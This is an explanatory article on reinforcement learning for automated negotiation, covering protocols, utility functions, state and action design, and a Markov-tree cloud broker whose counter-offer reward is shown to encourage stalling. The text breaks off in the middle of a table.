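# Reinforcement learning for negotiation with rewards only at agreement or rejection

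## How agents negotiate and how they learn from reward

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software agents act for one or both parties. The parties exchange offers over a price, a delivery date or the terms of a service until they agree or give up. Many agents follow rules that a programmer wrote. An agent that uses reinforcement learning finds its rules by trial and error. It negotiates many times, receives a number called a reward that scores how well it did, and shifts towards the responses that earned more.

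A simple way to reward a negotiating agent is to give it a single reward at the end, high for an agreement and low for a failure. The designer then doesn't have to judge whether an opening offer was clever or a concession came too soon. But the agent must work out which of its moves, perhaps a dozen turns earlier, led to the result. The reward also doesn't reflect whether the agreement was worth having, because it depends only on whether the parties agreed.

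### Alternating offers

Most work on negotiation between two parties (bilateral negotiation) builds on the alternating offers protocol, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982 using the example of two people dividing a pie. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) describes how one party opens with an offer and the other can accept it, walk away, or make a counter-offer. Accepting ends the negotiation with an agreement, while a counter-offer passes the turn back to the first party. If the parties neither agree nor walk away, the negotiation ends at a deadline, which may be a number of rounds or an amount of clock time. The deadline was three minutes in the 2015 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest between negotiating programs.

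Offers usually cover several issues, which are the items to settle, such as price or storage space. A complete offer names a value for every issue. An agent compares offers by giving each a single number, its utility. In *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies*, Pittl, Mach and Schikuta (2025) found that the dominant way to calculate utility is to score each issue separately, multiply each score by a weight for the issue's importance, and add up the results.

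U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Commonly, the weights sum to 1 and each score runs from 0 at the worst acceptable value to 1 at the most desirable one. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), a study of agents that track a human opponent's emotions, still scores each issue from 0 to 1 and uses weights that sum to 1.

Suppose a firm wants to rent storage. It hopes to pay 40 a month and will pay at most 100. It would like 1,000 gigabytes but can manage with 200. Price has a weight of 0.6 and storage 0.4. An offer of 800 gigabytes at 70 scores 0.5 on price and 0.75 on storage, so its utility is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6. An offer of 1,000 gigabytes at 80 also has a utility of 0.6. The firm values the two offers equally, but the provider may strongly prefer one of them, so the two sides can help each other in ways they couldn't if they were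 negotiating over price alone.

The limits of 100 and 200 are the firm's reservation values, the worst terms it should accept. A plain weighted sum does not enforce them, since a very low price could outweigh a uselessly small amount of storage. Pittl and colleagues describe a strategy by Son and Sim that sets the whole utility to zero when any issue falls outside its acceptable range. They also describe a small floor, around 0.01, that Son and co-workers add so that a barely acceptable deal ranks above failure. Without it, a deal exactly at the reservation value on every issue would score 0, which is also a natural score for no deal.

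*An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai, 2021) defines the reservation value differently, as the utility a negotiator receives if there is no agreement. The two definitions are the same when an agent's limits are based on what it would have without the deal. For example, a buyer who can get the same storage elsewhere for 100 should not pay more than 100 here.

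If a buyer will pay up to 100 and a seller will accept as little as 70, every price in between lies in the zone of possible agreement, the set of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. The trade creates a total gain of 30. At a price of 80, the buyer captures 20 of it, a surplus share of two thirds. If the seller's minimum were 120 instead, the zone would be empty and the negotiation should end without a deal. Agents normally keep their utility functions and reservation values private, so repeated refusals may mean either that the zone is empty or that the opponent is holding out.

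### Two meanings of "rejection"

The literature uses "rejection" to mean either turning down an offer or ending the talks. In the protocol that Aydoğan and colleagues formalise, an agent rejects an offer by making a counter-offer, which overrides it, and the talks continue. Ending the talks is a separate action, which they call "end". They also define a second protocol in which agents vote to accept or reject each bid and cannot walk away, so an agent can reject every bid and the negotiation will still run until the deadline.

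In Rajavel and Thangarathinam's *Optimizing Negotiation Conflict in the Cloud Service Negotiation Framework* (2015), agents can accept, reject or counter-offer, and a rejection ends the negotiation in "break-off". Pittl and colleagues use "reject" in both senses on one page. They report Rubinstein's rule that a party may reject an offer and continue bargaining, then list rejection and counter-offer as alternatives.

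If a designer attaches a low reward to "rejection", its effect depends on what the word means. If it means any refused offer, the agent gets the low reward when the opponent turns down an ambitious opening bid, even if the two later reach a good deal. If it means break-off, the agent gets the low reward only when one side ends the talks without a deal. It is clearer to say that an agent *refuses* an offer and *breaks off* a negotiation. *No deal* means that the negotiation ended without agreement, whether by break-off or because time ran out.

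### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning models a task as a loop between an agent and its environment. The environment is everything outside the agent's control, which in a negotiation includes the opponent. Each pass through the loop goes as follows.

The agent starts from a **state**, a summary of the negotiation history (the offers, counter-offers and messages so far), the time left and the agent's own limits. It then picks an **action**, which can be to accept, break off, or make a counter-offer that concedes more or less. Its **policy** is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The opponent then replies, and the negotiation moves to a new state. This **transition** is probabilistic because the agent can't control the reply. After an offer of 70, for example, the opponent might accept with probability 0.2, counter with probability 0.7 and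 break off with probability 0.1. Finally, the agent receives a **reward**, which may be zero.

The usual mathematical model of this loop, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that helps predict the future. A summary of a negotiation may leave out some of this information, such as the opponent's earlier concessions, which may be useful for predicting its next one.

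A learner tries to maximise the **return**, which is the sum of the rewards from the present turn to the end of the negotiation. Later rewards may count for less. The **discount factor**, written γ and set between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward by one more multiplication for every turn of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Because the opponent's replies are uncertain, the learner looks for the policy with the highest *expected* return, meaning the average over many negotiations.

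A reward is **terminal** when the agent receives it on the last turn and gets zero on every earlier turn. The sum of discounted rewards then has only one nonzero term. With a terminal reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, an agreement on the third turn gives a return of 0.81, and the same agreement on the tenth turn gives about 0.39. With γ = 1, both give a return of 1. Discounting therefore gives an agent an incentive to settle early, even if the reward itself doesn't depend on time.

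Sengupta and colleagues use a terminal reward. Their agent receives 0 after each turn while the negotiation continues. If the negotiation ends in agreement, the agent receives the utility of the agreed terms, which is at most 1. If it ends in no deal, the agent receives −1.

This is a utility reward because better terms earn a higher reward. An agreement-only reward would give one fixed amount for any agreement and less for no deal. The −1 is the reward for no deal, which the designer chooses, and it need not equal the reservation value, which depends on the owner's circumstances. Sengupta and colleagues define a negotiator's utility after failing to agree as its reservation value, but they train their learner with the −1 instead.

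### Cloud contracts and threshold rules

Two learning schemes that tie reward to agreement come from research on cloud computing. Both aim to automate the negotiation of service level agreements, the contracts that state what a provider of computing power or storage promises its customer. One scheme models the negotiation as a Markov tree, a decision tree of negotiation states and uncertain replies. The other uses behaviour learning, in which the agent picks among named patterns of conceding.

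Large providers generally write these contracts. Rajavel and Thangarathinam give the example of a standard promise of 99.9% availability, which a customer can only accept or reject. Such a template doesn't suit a customer with unusual needs, even though a provider with idle machines might gladly sell capacity on other terms. In their proposed system, a broker agent acting for the customer has a fixed number of rounds to negotiate price, time slot, deadline, policy and security level with a provider's agent.

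The market for such agents was mostly a projection. Pittl and colleagues describe the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, a neutral trading platform that opened in 2015 with four providers and closed in 2016. They add that published negotiation strategies exist only as prototypes, with almost no public, maintained code.

Their survey shows how unusual it was to let an agent learn its responses. The typical method was a utility threshold. In one version the agent accepts an offer above an upper threshold, breaks off below a lower one and counter-offers in between. Dastjerdi and Buyya's agent accepts whenever the offer it has received is worth more to it than the counter-offer it was about to send. Other designers lower the bar as the deadline nears. Son and co-workers use the rule

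next threshold = threshold − threshold × (t/τ)^λ

where t is the current round, τ the deadline and λ a setting for how the agent concedes over time. With τ = 10 and λ = 1, a threshold of 0.80 drops to 0.72 after the first round and to about 0.58 after the second. A threshold rule is a policy in the sense above, but a designer fixes its form beforehand and no reward shapes it.

Pittl and colleagues sorted 26 papers by how the agent decides on its response:

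| Decision method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Utility thresholds | 12 |
| Something else | 3 |
| No method given | 11 |

Twelve of the 15 papers that give a method use thresholds, though that is fewer than half of all 26 papers. The 12 may be an overcount, because according to the survey, one of them mentions decision-making without giving details. The other three use the Markov tree, behaviour learning and if-then rules. Rajavel and Thangarathinam wrote both of the learning papers, so in this sample the idea of rewarding agreement comes only from their work.

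The count is also older than its publication date suggests, because Pittl and colleagues ran their keyword search in June 2018. They left out anything published before 2014 and kept only strategies for cloud contracts. Learning is far more common in automated negotiation as a whole. Sengupta and colleagues point to a couple of decades of reinforcement-learning studies before their own. In the Leiden doctoral dissertation *Learning in Automated Negotiation*, Renting (2025) developed agents by end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns its whole strategy instead of tuning or choosing among strategies that people wrote. Renting judged this the most promising way to reduce human-induced bias in an agent's design.

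### A buyer's final offer

A small example is enough to compare rewards. A buyer has a budget of 100, which is its reservation value, and time for one last offer. It can choose among four prices, and the seller is more likely to accept a higher one.

| Offer | Probability that the seller accepts |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.30 |
| 75 | 0.60 |
| 95 | 0.95 |
| 110 | 1.00 |

If the seller refuses, time runs out and there is no deal.

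The state is the last turn of a negotiation with a budget of 100. The actions are the four prices, and a policy picks one or mixes between them. The two possible transitions are to agreement and to no deal, with the probabilities in the table. The buyer does not know these probabilities at the start and has to estimate them by making offers in many similar negotiations. If a buyer always offers 75, its deal rate, the share of its negotiations that end in agreement, will settle near 60%.

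The probabilities can represent a group of sellers with different costs, each of whom accepts any price that covers their cost. Thirty percent would sell for 60 or less, while 5% need more than 95. If a seller's cost is above 100, the zone of possible agreement is empty.

The offer of 110 is over budget, but the alternating offers protocol allows it. A designer could forbid such offers, as Sengupta and colleagues do by allowing their agent to bid only above its reservation value, but this buyer has no such rule. It also has no later turn to discount, so the ranking of the four offers depends only on the acceptance probabilities and the reward for each way the negotiation can end.

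## Turning the negotiation history into a state and concessions into actions

The buyer with one offer left needed almost no state, because no later turn depended on what it did. A buyer with ten turns left has to decide how fast to concede, and the offers so far are its best evidence of how the seller will respond. The designer must compress those offers into a state small enough to learn from and choose which moves the agent can make. These choices are made before the agent receives any reward, and they limit what it can learn from rewards.

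### What a state has to contain

A state that meets the requirement of a Markov decision process, by leaving out nothing that would improve the agent's predictions, has the Markov property. Write h for everything the agent has seen so far, s for the state that summarises it and a for the agent's action. The property holds if

P(next state, reward | s, a) = P(next state, reward | h, a)

for every history h that has s as its summary.

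The complete history passes this test trivially, but it is hard to learn from because an agent estimates an action's value by trying it repeatedly in the same state. Even if each side can name only four prices, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of ten offers, so the agent will rarely meet the same one twice.

Some useful information, such as the opponent's reservation value, never appears in the negotiation history. Researchers call a task like this a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the agent receives observations that only partly reveal the true state. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a language-model seller bargains with several buyers at once without seeing their budgets, so its policy has to draw on past offers and messages.

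*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a belief, which assigns a probability to each type of opponent the agent might be facing, is not enough to summarize the negotiation history. In the benchmark, language-model agents bargain over a price with a simulated counterpart whose reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden. Calculating the best possible play required a state with the Markov property. The belief alone lacked it because the counterpart's chance of accepting depends partly on how fast the agent has recently conceded, and its next offer depends on its last one. Even an agent that knew the counterpart's exact type could mispredict the reply if it forgot its own recent offers. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the counterpart's last two offers, the agent's own last three, measures of how quickly and how rigidly the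 agent has been conceding, and a record of who opened.

How much the state needs to hold depends on the opponent. The buyer's past offers are essential for predicting the seller's next price if the seller imitates the buyer's concessions, but they don't help if the seller lowers its price on a fixed schedule.

### Two sellers with the same last offer

Suppose a buyer with a budget of 100 has offered 50, 55, 60 and 65. One seller has replied with 120, 110, 100 and 90, and another with 120, 90, 90 and 90. The latest offers are 65 and 90 in both cases, but the first seller is conceding steadily and the second has stopped. The buyer's utility falls linearly from 1 at a price of 20 to 0 at a price of 120, so 90 is worth 0.30 and the budget of 100 corresponds to a reservation value of 0.20.

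In this example, waiting one more turn brings the steady seller down to 80, while the stopped seller repeats 90 with probability 0.8 and breaks off with probability 0.2. A deal scores its utility, and no deal scores 0. Accepting now is worth 0.30 against either seller. Waiting is worth 0.40 against the steady seller and 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 against the stopped one, so the buyer should wait in the first case and accept in the second.

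If the state is the same for both sellers and the buyer meets them equally often, waiting appears to be worth 0.32, so the buyer learns to wait for both. It would average 0.35 if it could tell them apart, waiting for the steady seller and accepting from the stopped one. If four fifths of the sellers in training are the stopped kind, waiting appears to be worth only 0.27, and the buyer learns to accept from both. The policy it learns for this state therefore depends on the mix of sellers in training.

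Published methods encode the negotiation history differently. *Acquisition of a Concession Strategy in Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Yasumura, Kamiryo and colleagues, 2009) uses two numbers: the gap between the two sides' latest offers and the difference between their total concessions. *RLBOA* (Bakker, Hammond and colleagues, 2019), a framework for building negotiating agents, divides the utility scale into ten equal bins. Its state records the bins of each side's last two offers and which of five time bins the negotiation is in. Sengupta and colleagues use the exact utilities of each side's last three offers and the share of time used. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Renting, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) records each side's latest offer and how often each side has proposed each possible value.

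| Encoding | Steady seller | Stopped seller |
|---|---|---|
| Latest offers only | 0.55 and 0.30 | 0.55 and 0.30 |
| Yasumura and colleagues: gap, concession balance | −0.25, −0.15 | −0.25, −0.15 |
| Bakker and colleagues: seller's last two bins | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Sengupta and colleagues: seller's last three utilities | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Renting and colleagues: share of the seller's offers at each price | 25% each at 120, 110, 100 and 90 | 25% at 120, 75% at 90 |

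The concession balance fails here because both sellers have come down by 30 in total. The state that Yasumura and colleagues use also leaves out elapsed time, so the agent can't tell an early round from the last one, except from the gap, which tends to narrow over time. In one of their experiments, negotiations could fail only by running past the deadline, and failures rose during training without coming down again. Yasumura and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of correcting early moves, but the lack of time information is another likely cause.

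The bins separate this pair but would miss a slower concession. Prices of 97, 95, 93 and 91 all have utilities between 0.2 and 0.3, so a seller who comes down by 2 a turn looks the same as one who has stopped. Finer bins would help, but the agent's table of values would grow quickly. Four offers with ten possible bins each, combined with five time bins, give 50,000 states, and twenty utility bins would give 800,000. Recording the exact offers would require far more. The largest test domain that Bakker and colleagues use has 46,656 possible offers, so there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of four offers.

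The number of past offers in the state also matters. One opponent in the same experiments is a tit-for-tat agent that compares the learner's latest offer with the one two offers earlier and concedes in proportion to the change. The learner's state holds only its last two offers, so it no longer includes the older offer in that comparison when the opponent responds.

Three exact utilities for each side would cover that case, and Sengupta and colleagues criticise the bins for discarding information. But any fixed window eventually drops older offers. Once a seller has offered 90 three times, the window can't show whether the seller came down from 120 or never moved. Sengupta and colleagues handle longer patterns outside the state. A separate neural network takes a sequence of the opponent's offers and estimates which of several known negotiators the opponent most resembles. The agent then switches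 to a policy trained against that negotiator. Adding the agent's own offers to the sequence did not make the network noticeably more accurate.

### Keeping the terms, or the whole conversation

Describing offers by their utility lets the same agent negotiate over different things. Laptops and holidays have no terms in common, but the agent's utility for either is a number between 0 and 1. But the agent can't tell from that number which terms the opponent asked for. The firm renting storage would record the same state whether the provider proposed 800 gigabytes at 70 or 1,000 gigabytes at 80, since both are worth 0.6 to the firm, and would lose a clue about whether the provider cares more about price or capacity.

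Renting and colleagues keep the terms of the offers by representing the negotiation as a graph. A central node connects to a node for each issue, and each issue node connects to a node for each of its possible values. A value's node stores its weight in the agent's utility, whether each side included it in its latest offer, and the share of each side's offers that contained it. The central node stores the number of issues and the progress towards the deadline. A neural network passes information along the links and applies the same calculation to every value, so one policy can handle negotiations with different numbers of issues.

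The shares show how frequent offers were, without their order. A seller who offered 120, 110, 100 and then 90 produces the same state as one who offered 100, 110, 120 and then 90, though only the first conceded with every new offer. Renting and colleagues acknowledge that a network with memory, processing the full sequence of offers, might have been better. They used summary statistics because the extra computation would have made the work much harder.

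Language-model agents can reread the whole conversation. *Learning to Sell* (2026) gives a seller with several products and buyers the full dialogue and a structured record that lists every price offer in order, counts the messages exchanged with each buyer, and marks whether that buyer is still active. The seller also sees its own costs and how many messages it has left. Such an agent can distinguish all the histories above, but it still has to learn which parts of a long text matter.

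A complete transcript can also lack information the decision depends on. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) train sellers in negotiations that stop after 12 rounds, but the prompts don't mention this limit. Because the limit is fixed, a seller can in principle learn to infer the time left from the length of the dialogue. The transcript would not be enough if the limit varied between negotiations.

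The agent's own circumstances may change too. *A Learning Based Approach to Modelling Bilateral Adaptive Agent Negotiations* (Narayanan, 2008) describes an agent that negotiates with broadcasters for a television programme on behalf of a travelling salesman. During the talks, the salesman learns that his bonus will shrink and lowers the price he is willing to pay. Another of his agents also claims some of the bandwidth the negotiator was using, which makes the negotiator less able to hold out. If the state contains neither the current budget nor the available bandwidth, the best action in the same state differs before and after the change. Narayanan models such negotiations as non-stationary, meaning that the transition probabilities may change over time.

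### Conceding on a schedule

Long before most of these agents, designers had a standard way to decide how much to concede. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, set out a family of formulas for software agents that would negotiate on behalf of departments at British Telecom. For a buyer, the price offered at time t is

offer(t) = min + α(t) × (max − min)

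α(t) = k + (1 − k) × (t/T)^(1/β)

Here min is the lowest price in the buyer's range, max is its reservation value and T is the deadline. The constant k sets the opening offer, and when k = 0 the buyer opens at min. A seller uses 1 − α(t) in place of α(t), so its price falls instead of rising.

The exponent 1/β controls when the agent concedes. For a buyer who opens at 50, has a limit of 100 and negotiates for ten rounds, the formula gives these offers:

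| Round | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 86.2 |
| 5 | 51.6 | 75.0 | 93.5 |
| 8 | 66.4 | 90.0 | 97.8 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When β is below 1, the exponent is above 1 and the agent concedes little until the deadline is close. Faratin and colleagues call this a Boulware tactic. When β is above 1, the agent makes most of its concessions early, which they call a Conceder tactic. Every curve reaches the reservation value at the deadline without going past it.

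The same curve works for utilities. The agent's target at time t is then

target(t) = Umin + (1 − α(t)) × (Umax − Umin)

where Umax is its best utility and Umin the lowest it will accept. Bakker and colleagues write e for β and print the rising function where the falling one belongs. Taken literally, their version would make the agent open at its minimum and demand more over time, which contradicts their own description of it.

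*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) still uses the formula, for a freight broker that raises its offer from a minimum rate towards a target rate. The broker uses β = 3 when the target is at most 4% above the minimum, β = 1 up to 8%, and β = 0.4 beyond that. Halfway through the negotiation, it has covered 79%, 50% or 18% of the distance, respectively, so it concedes most slowly when there is most money to save.

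As a policy, the schedule has only the time as its state, so a buyer following it would make the same next offer to the seller who concedes steadily and to the one who has stopped. Faratin and colleagues also defined tactics that imitate the opponent's recent concessions, which can't start until the opponent has made enough offers to imitate. A learner could keep the formula and choose only β, which is much like choosing among named behaviours. The designs below let the learner decide more directly at each turn.

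### What the agent can choose

In *Deep reinforcement learning for acceptance strategy in bilateral negotiations* (Razeghi, Yavuz and Aydoğan, 2020), the learner decides only whether to accept the current offer or refuse it and make a counter-offer. A separate, fixed strategy chooses the counter-offers. The learner's state has five numbers: the opponent's current offer, that offer minus the reservation value, the time, the utility of the agent's own planned next offer, and a target utility. The target is always 0.8, and the first two numbers change together whenever the reservation value stays the same, so within one negotiation the learner has only three independent inputs. None of them is an earlier offer, so the learner can't distinguish the steady seller from the stopped one unless the bidding strategy responds to them with different planned offers.

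This agent learned to refuse early offers from an opponent that concedes late, but it can't learn to open higher, concede more slowly or trade one issue for another.

Bakker and colleagues do the opposite, learning the bids and fixing the acceptance rule. The agent can make its opening offer in any bin, and then moves its target up one bin, down one bin or not at all. With ten bins, each move changes the target by about 0.1, so the agent can't hold out at 0.9 and then drop to 0.5 on the last turn. It accepts any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make. Lowering the target therefore also makes acceptance more likely, so the agent learns something about when to accept even though accepting isn't one of its actions.

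Sengupta and colleagues have the agent choose a continuous target utility, which removes the limit on step size. The agent can choose any target above its reservation value, so it can concede sharply, hold its position or take back an earlier concession. *TERMS-Bench*, by contrast, allows offers to move only towards the other side.

An agent can also choose how much to concede. Yasumura and colleagues let theirs pick a rate from 1% to 10%, which it applies to the distance between the opponent's utility for the agent's last offer and the highest utility the opponent could get. There is no zero rate, so the agent has to concede something each time. Over ten concessions, it can cover from just under 10% of the original distance, at 1% each time, to about 65%, at 10% each time.

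The agent that Renting and colleagues train picks a value for each issue, rather than one number for the whole offer, and separately decides whether to accept. With six issues of six values each, the network needs to score only 36 values to choose among 46,656 possible offers. The agent can discover trades between issues without a separate component to construct them.

Drawing each issue's value separately from its own probabilities restricts the agent in a subtler way, because it can't alternate between two offers that differ on more than one issue without also mixing their terms. Suppose the storage firm wants to alternate between 800 gigabytes at 70 and 1,000 gigabytes at 80, each worth 0.6 to it. Separate draws would also produce 800 gigabytes at 80, worth 0.5, and 1,000 gigabytes at 70, worth 0.7.

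A designer can avoid such accidental combinations by giving the agent a list of complete offers. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026), the learner first chooses a partner and then one of the legal offers the environment generated for that pair. It can't make an offer that the environment didn't generate.

Language-model agents have the widest choice of actions because they also write the message that goes with the offer. Tabacof and Joglekar train sellers that produce two or three sentences and a structured action, which is either an acceptance or a counter-offer on some of the seven to ten issues. A ledger holds the current terms, and a counter-offer replaces only the terms it names. The seller can therefore bargain over price without restating the delivery date, but a careless concession also stays in the ledger until one side changes it.

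Most of these learners have no action that breaks off the talks, so they can't learn from any reward when to walk away. The agents of Razeghi, Bakker, Renting, and Tabacof and Joglekar can end a negotiation early only by reaching an agreement, and otherwise have to wait for the opponent or the deadline to end it. Yasumura and colleagues include break-off in some experiments, but a fixed rule triggers it when a straight-line forecast of the agent's utility at the deadline falls below its reservation value. In *TERMS-Bench* the agent itself can end the talks.

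### From a target utility to an offer

An agent that has chosen a target utility must still choose which terms to propose, because many different offers may match the target. The storage firm from the earlier example gives price a weight of 0.6 and capacity a weight of 0.4, and its target is 0.6. Suppose the provider has idle machines and cares mostly about price, so it gives price a weight of 0.8 and capacity a weight of 0.2. Its price score rises from 0 at a price of 40 to 1 at a price of 100, and its capacity score rises from 0 for supplying 1,000 gigabytes to 1 for supplying 200.

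| Offer | Firm's utility | Provider's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GB at 40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 500 GB at 55 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 800 GB at 70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 GB at 80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

All four offers have the same utility for the firm, but the last is worth more than twice as much to the provider as the first. Sengupta and colleagues suggest searching all possible offers for the one whose utility is closest to the target. The four offers tie under this simple rule, so the rule does not favor the one the provider is most likely to accept.

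Bakker and colleagues instead collect the offers in the target bin and propose the one that an opponent model rates best for the other side. The model estimates the opponent's preferences from how often each value appears in its offers. With a good estimate, the firm proposes 1,000 gigabytes at 80. If the estimate wrongly gives most weight to supplying less storage, the firm proposes 200 gigabytes at 40. The provider probably refuses, and the learner observes only that a target of 0.6 failed. The model also improves during the talks, so the same target may produce a poor offer early and a good one later. The state doesn't record how much the model has improved, which is another departure from the Markov property.

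Pittl and colleagues describe strategies that search for offers with a genetic algorithm instead of fixing a target first. The algorithm repeatedly varies candidate offers and selects among them. Each candidate's score is the agent's own utility plus a weight w times an estimate of the opponent's utility, and the agent concedes more by raising w.

Yasumura and colleagues' agent first decides how much better the next offer should be for the opponent, then chooses the offer that is best for itself among those that meet this requirement. In one of their examples, a seller and a buyer negotiate over three issues, each with values from 0 to 5. The seller wants high values and weights the issues 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The buyer wants low values, scores each issue as 5 minus its value, and weights the issues 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The seller opens with 4 on every issue, which gives it a utility of 4.0 and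 the buyer 1.0.

The buyer's maximum utility is 5, so a concession of 10% must raise its utility by 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4, to 1.4. The seller keeps the most utility by conceding on the third issue, which matters most to the buyer, and taking the maximum on the other two. The resulting offer is 5, 5 and 2.2. The buyer's utility is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4, and the seller's is 2.5 + 1.0 + 0.66 = 4.16. This is higher than the seller's utility before, so it has made a concession, measured by the buyer's gain, without losing any utility itself.

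The calculation works because, in most of their experiments, Yasumura and colleagues assume that the agent knows the opponent's preferences. An agent that had to guess them could give up utility on an issue the opponent barely cares about.

### Offers beyond the reservation value

A rule against offers over budget, such as the bid of 110 in the one-offer example, may still allow some of them. In the framework of Bakker and colleagues, an agent that tries to move below the bin containing its reservation value stays in its current bin. Because the limit applies to whole bins, an agent with a reservation value of 0.25 can still use the bin from 0.2 to 0.3, which may contain offers worth slightly less than 0.25.

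The continuous version has a similar gap. Sengupta and colleagues apply the limit to the target utility, but the agent then proposes the available offer closest to that target. If the reservation value is 0.50, the target is 0.51 and the nearest available offers are worth 0.49 and 0.60, the agent proposes the one worth 0.49, which is below its reservation value. A designer can close both gaps by checking the selected offer, as well as the target, against the limit.

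Yasumura and colleagues set no such limit. Their agent accepts any offer better for it than its own last proposal, even if both are below its reservation value. It has to learn from the negative reward that follows a bad deal to avoid such deals. *TERMS-Bench* also permits offers below the reservation value but counts them as violations, so an evaluator can see how often an agent breaks its limit.

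In some environments, no agreement can be worse for the agent than failing to agree. Renting and colleagues give the agent 0 for failing to agree, which is also the utility of the worst possible agreement. Tabacof and Joglekar make failing to agree worse for the seller than the worst contract it could sign. An agent trained in either setting has no reason to learn a limit on what it accepts, and its action design would not impose one if its owner later had a better alternative.

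A limit built into the actions protects the owner only while it is correct. If the salesman's budget falls during the talks and nobody updates the limit, his agent can still agree to a price he can't afford.

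## Choosing responses with a Markov tree

An agent that picks each concession separately can overlook how one offer affects the next. A decision tree lets it plan ahead. The tree branches for every decision the agent could make and every reply the opponent might give, and each path ends in agreement or no deal. Rajavel and Thangarathinam designed a cloud broker around such a tree in 2015. They call the tree a stochastic decision tree, while Pittl and colleagues call it a Markov tree.

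Earlier brokers held a trial round, grouped customers and providers whose offers looked similar, and dropped the pairs that didn't fit. Rajavel and Thangarathinam object that a provider whose trial offer is far from what the customer wants may still concede later, so dropping the pair can lose a deal. Their broker keeps negotiating and chooses a response at every stage to avoid a break-off.

### The parts of the model

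The model has six parts:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the negotiation |
| D | The decisions available in each state: accept, reject or counter-offer |
| π | Policies, which select a decision in each state |
| p | The probability of moving from one state to another after a decision |
| R | The reward for making a decision in a state |
| H | The history of state transitions in past negotiations |

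This is a Markov decision process with a record of past transitions added. The goal is to find the sequence of decisions with the highest total expected reward.

Rajavel and Thangarathinam leave several of these parts vague. They don't list what a state contains, so it is unclear whether their broker could tell a provider who is conceding steadily from one who has stopped. The history H appears in the definition of the model but in none of the formulas that follow. They also use π both for the policy and for a number in their experiments that sets whether an agent concedes early or late.

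The paper's formula for the transition probabilities has a mistake. The probabilities of all the replies that could follow one decision should add up to 1, but the printed formula adds the probabilities of successive moves from state to state. If three moves in a row were certain, that sum would be 3. The example below uses the standard rule.

### Solving a two-round tree

Suppose the broker can make at most two offers. It opens at 60 or 80, and the provider accepts, makes a counter-offer or ends the negotiation.

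| Opening offer | Provider accepts | Provider counters | Provider breaks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If the provider counters, the broker makes a last offer of 80 or 95. The provider either accepts it or lets the negotiation end with no deal. Its chance of accepting depends on how the broker opened:

| Last offer | Chance of acceptance after opening at 60 | Chance of acceptance after opening at 80 |
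|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The tree starts with two branches, one for each opening offer, and each branch splits into three replies. Four of the six replies end the negotiation. The other two are counter-offers, each followed by two possible last offers, and each last offer has two possible replies. The tree therefore has twelve endings.

The broker solves the tree backwards, because it can't tell what a counter-offer is worth until it knows what it would do next. The value of a state is the expected reward from the best decision available there:

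V(s) = max over d of Σ p(s′ | s, d) × [r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, r is the reward for getting there, and γ is the discount factor. V is zero once the negotiation has ended.

Start with an agreement-only reward of 1 for a deal and 0 for no deal, without discounting. On the last turn, 95 is the better offer whichever way the broker opened. The state after a counter-offer is therefore worth 0.80 if the broker opened at 60 and 0.90 if it opened at 80. The two openings are worth

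60: 0.10 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.74

80: 0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.87

The broker should open at 80 and raise its offer to 95 if the provider counters. It will then reach a deal 87% of the time. With this reward, the price matters only through its effect on the chance of a deal.

### A reward for counter-offers

Rajavel and Thangarathinam use a different reward, giving their broker 1 when the provider accepts, 0.5 when the provider makes a counter-proposal and 0 when the provider rejects. Pittl and colleagues mention only the two ends of this scale, a high reward for agreement and a low one for rejection. The full reward isn't terminal, because the broker can receive the 0.5 many times before the negotiation ends.

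This changes the best plan in the example. If the broker adds up its rewards without discounting, the openings are worth

60: 0.10 × 1 + 0.80 × (0.50 + 0.80) = 1.14

80: 0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × (0.50 + 0.90) = 1.02

The broker now opens at 60, because the provider is more likely to counter that offer. The broker's chance of a deal falls from 87% to 74%, although the reward was meant to encourage agreement.

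The incentive to stall doesn't depend on these particular probabilities. An immediate acceptance is worth 1, while one counter-offer followed by an acceptance is worth 0.5 + γ, which is more whenever γ is above 0.5. Delaying by one more round after n counter-offers changes the return by γⁿ × (γ − 0.5), so each further delay also raises the return when γ is above 0.5. The table shows the return from an acceptance after different numbers of counter-offers.

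| Counter-offers before acceptance | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
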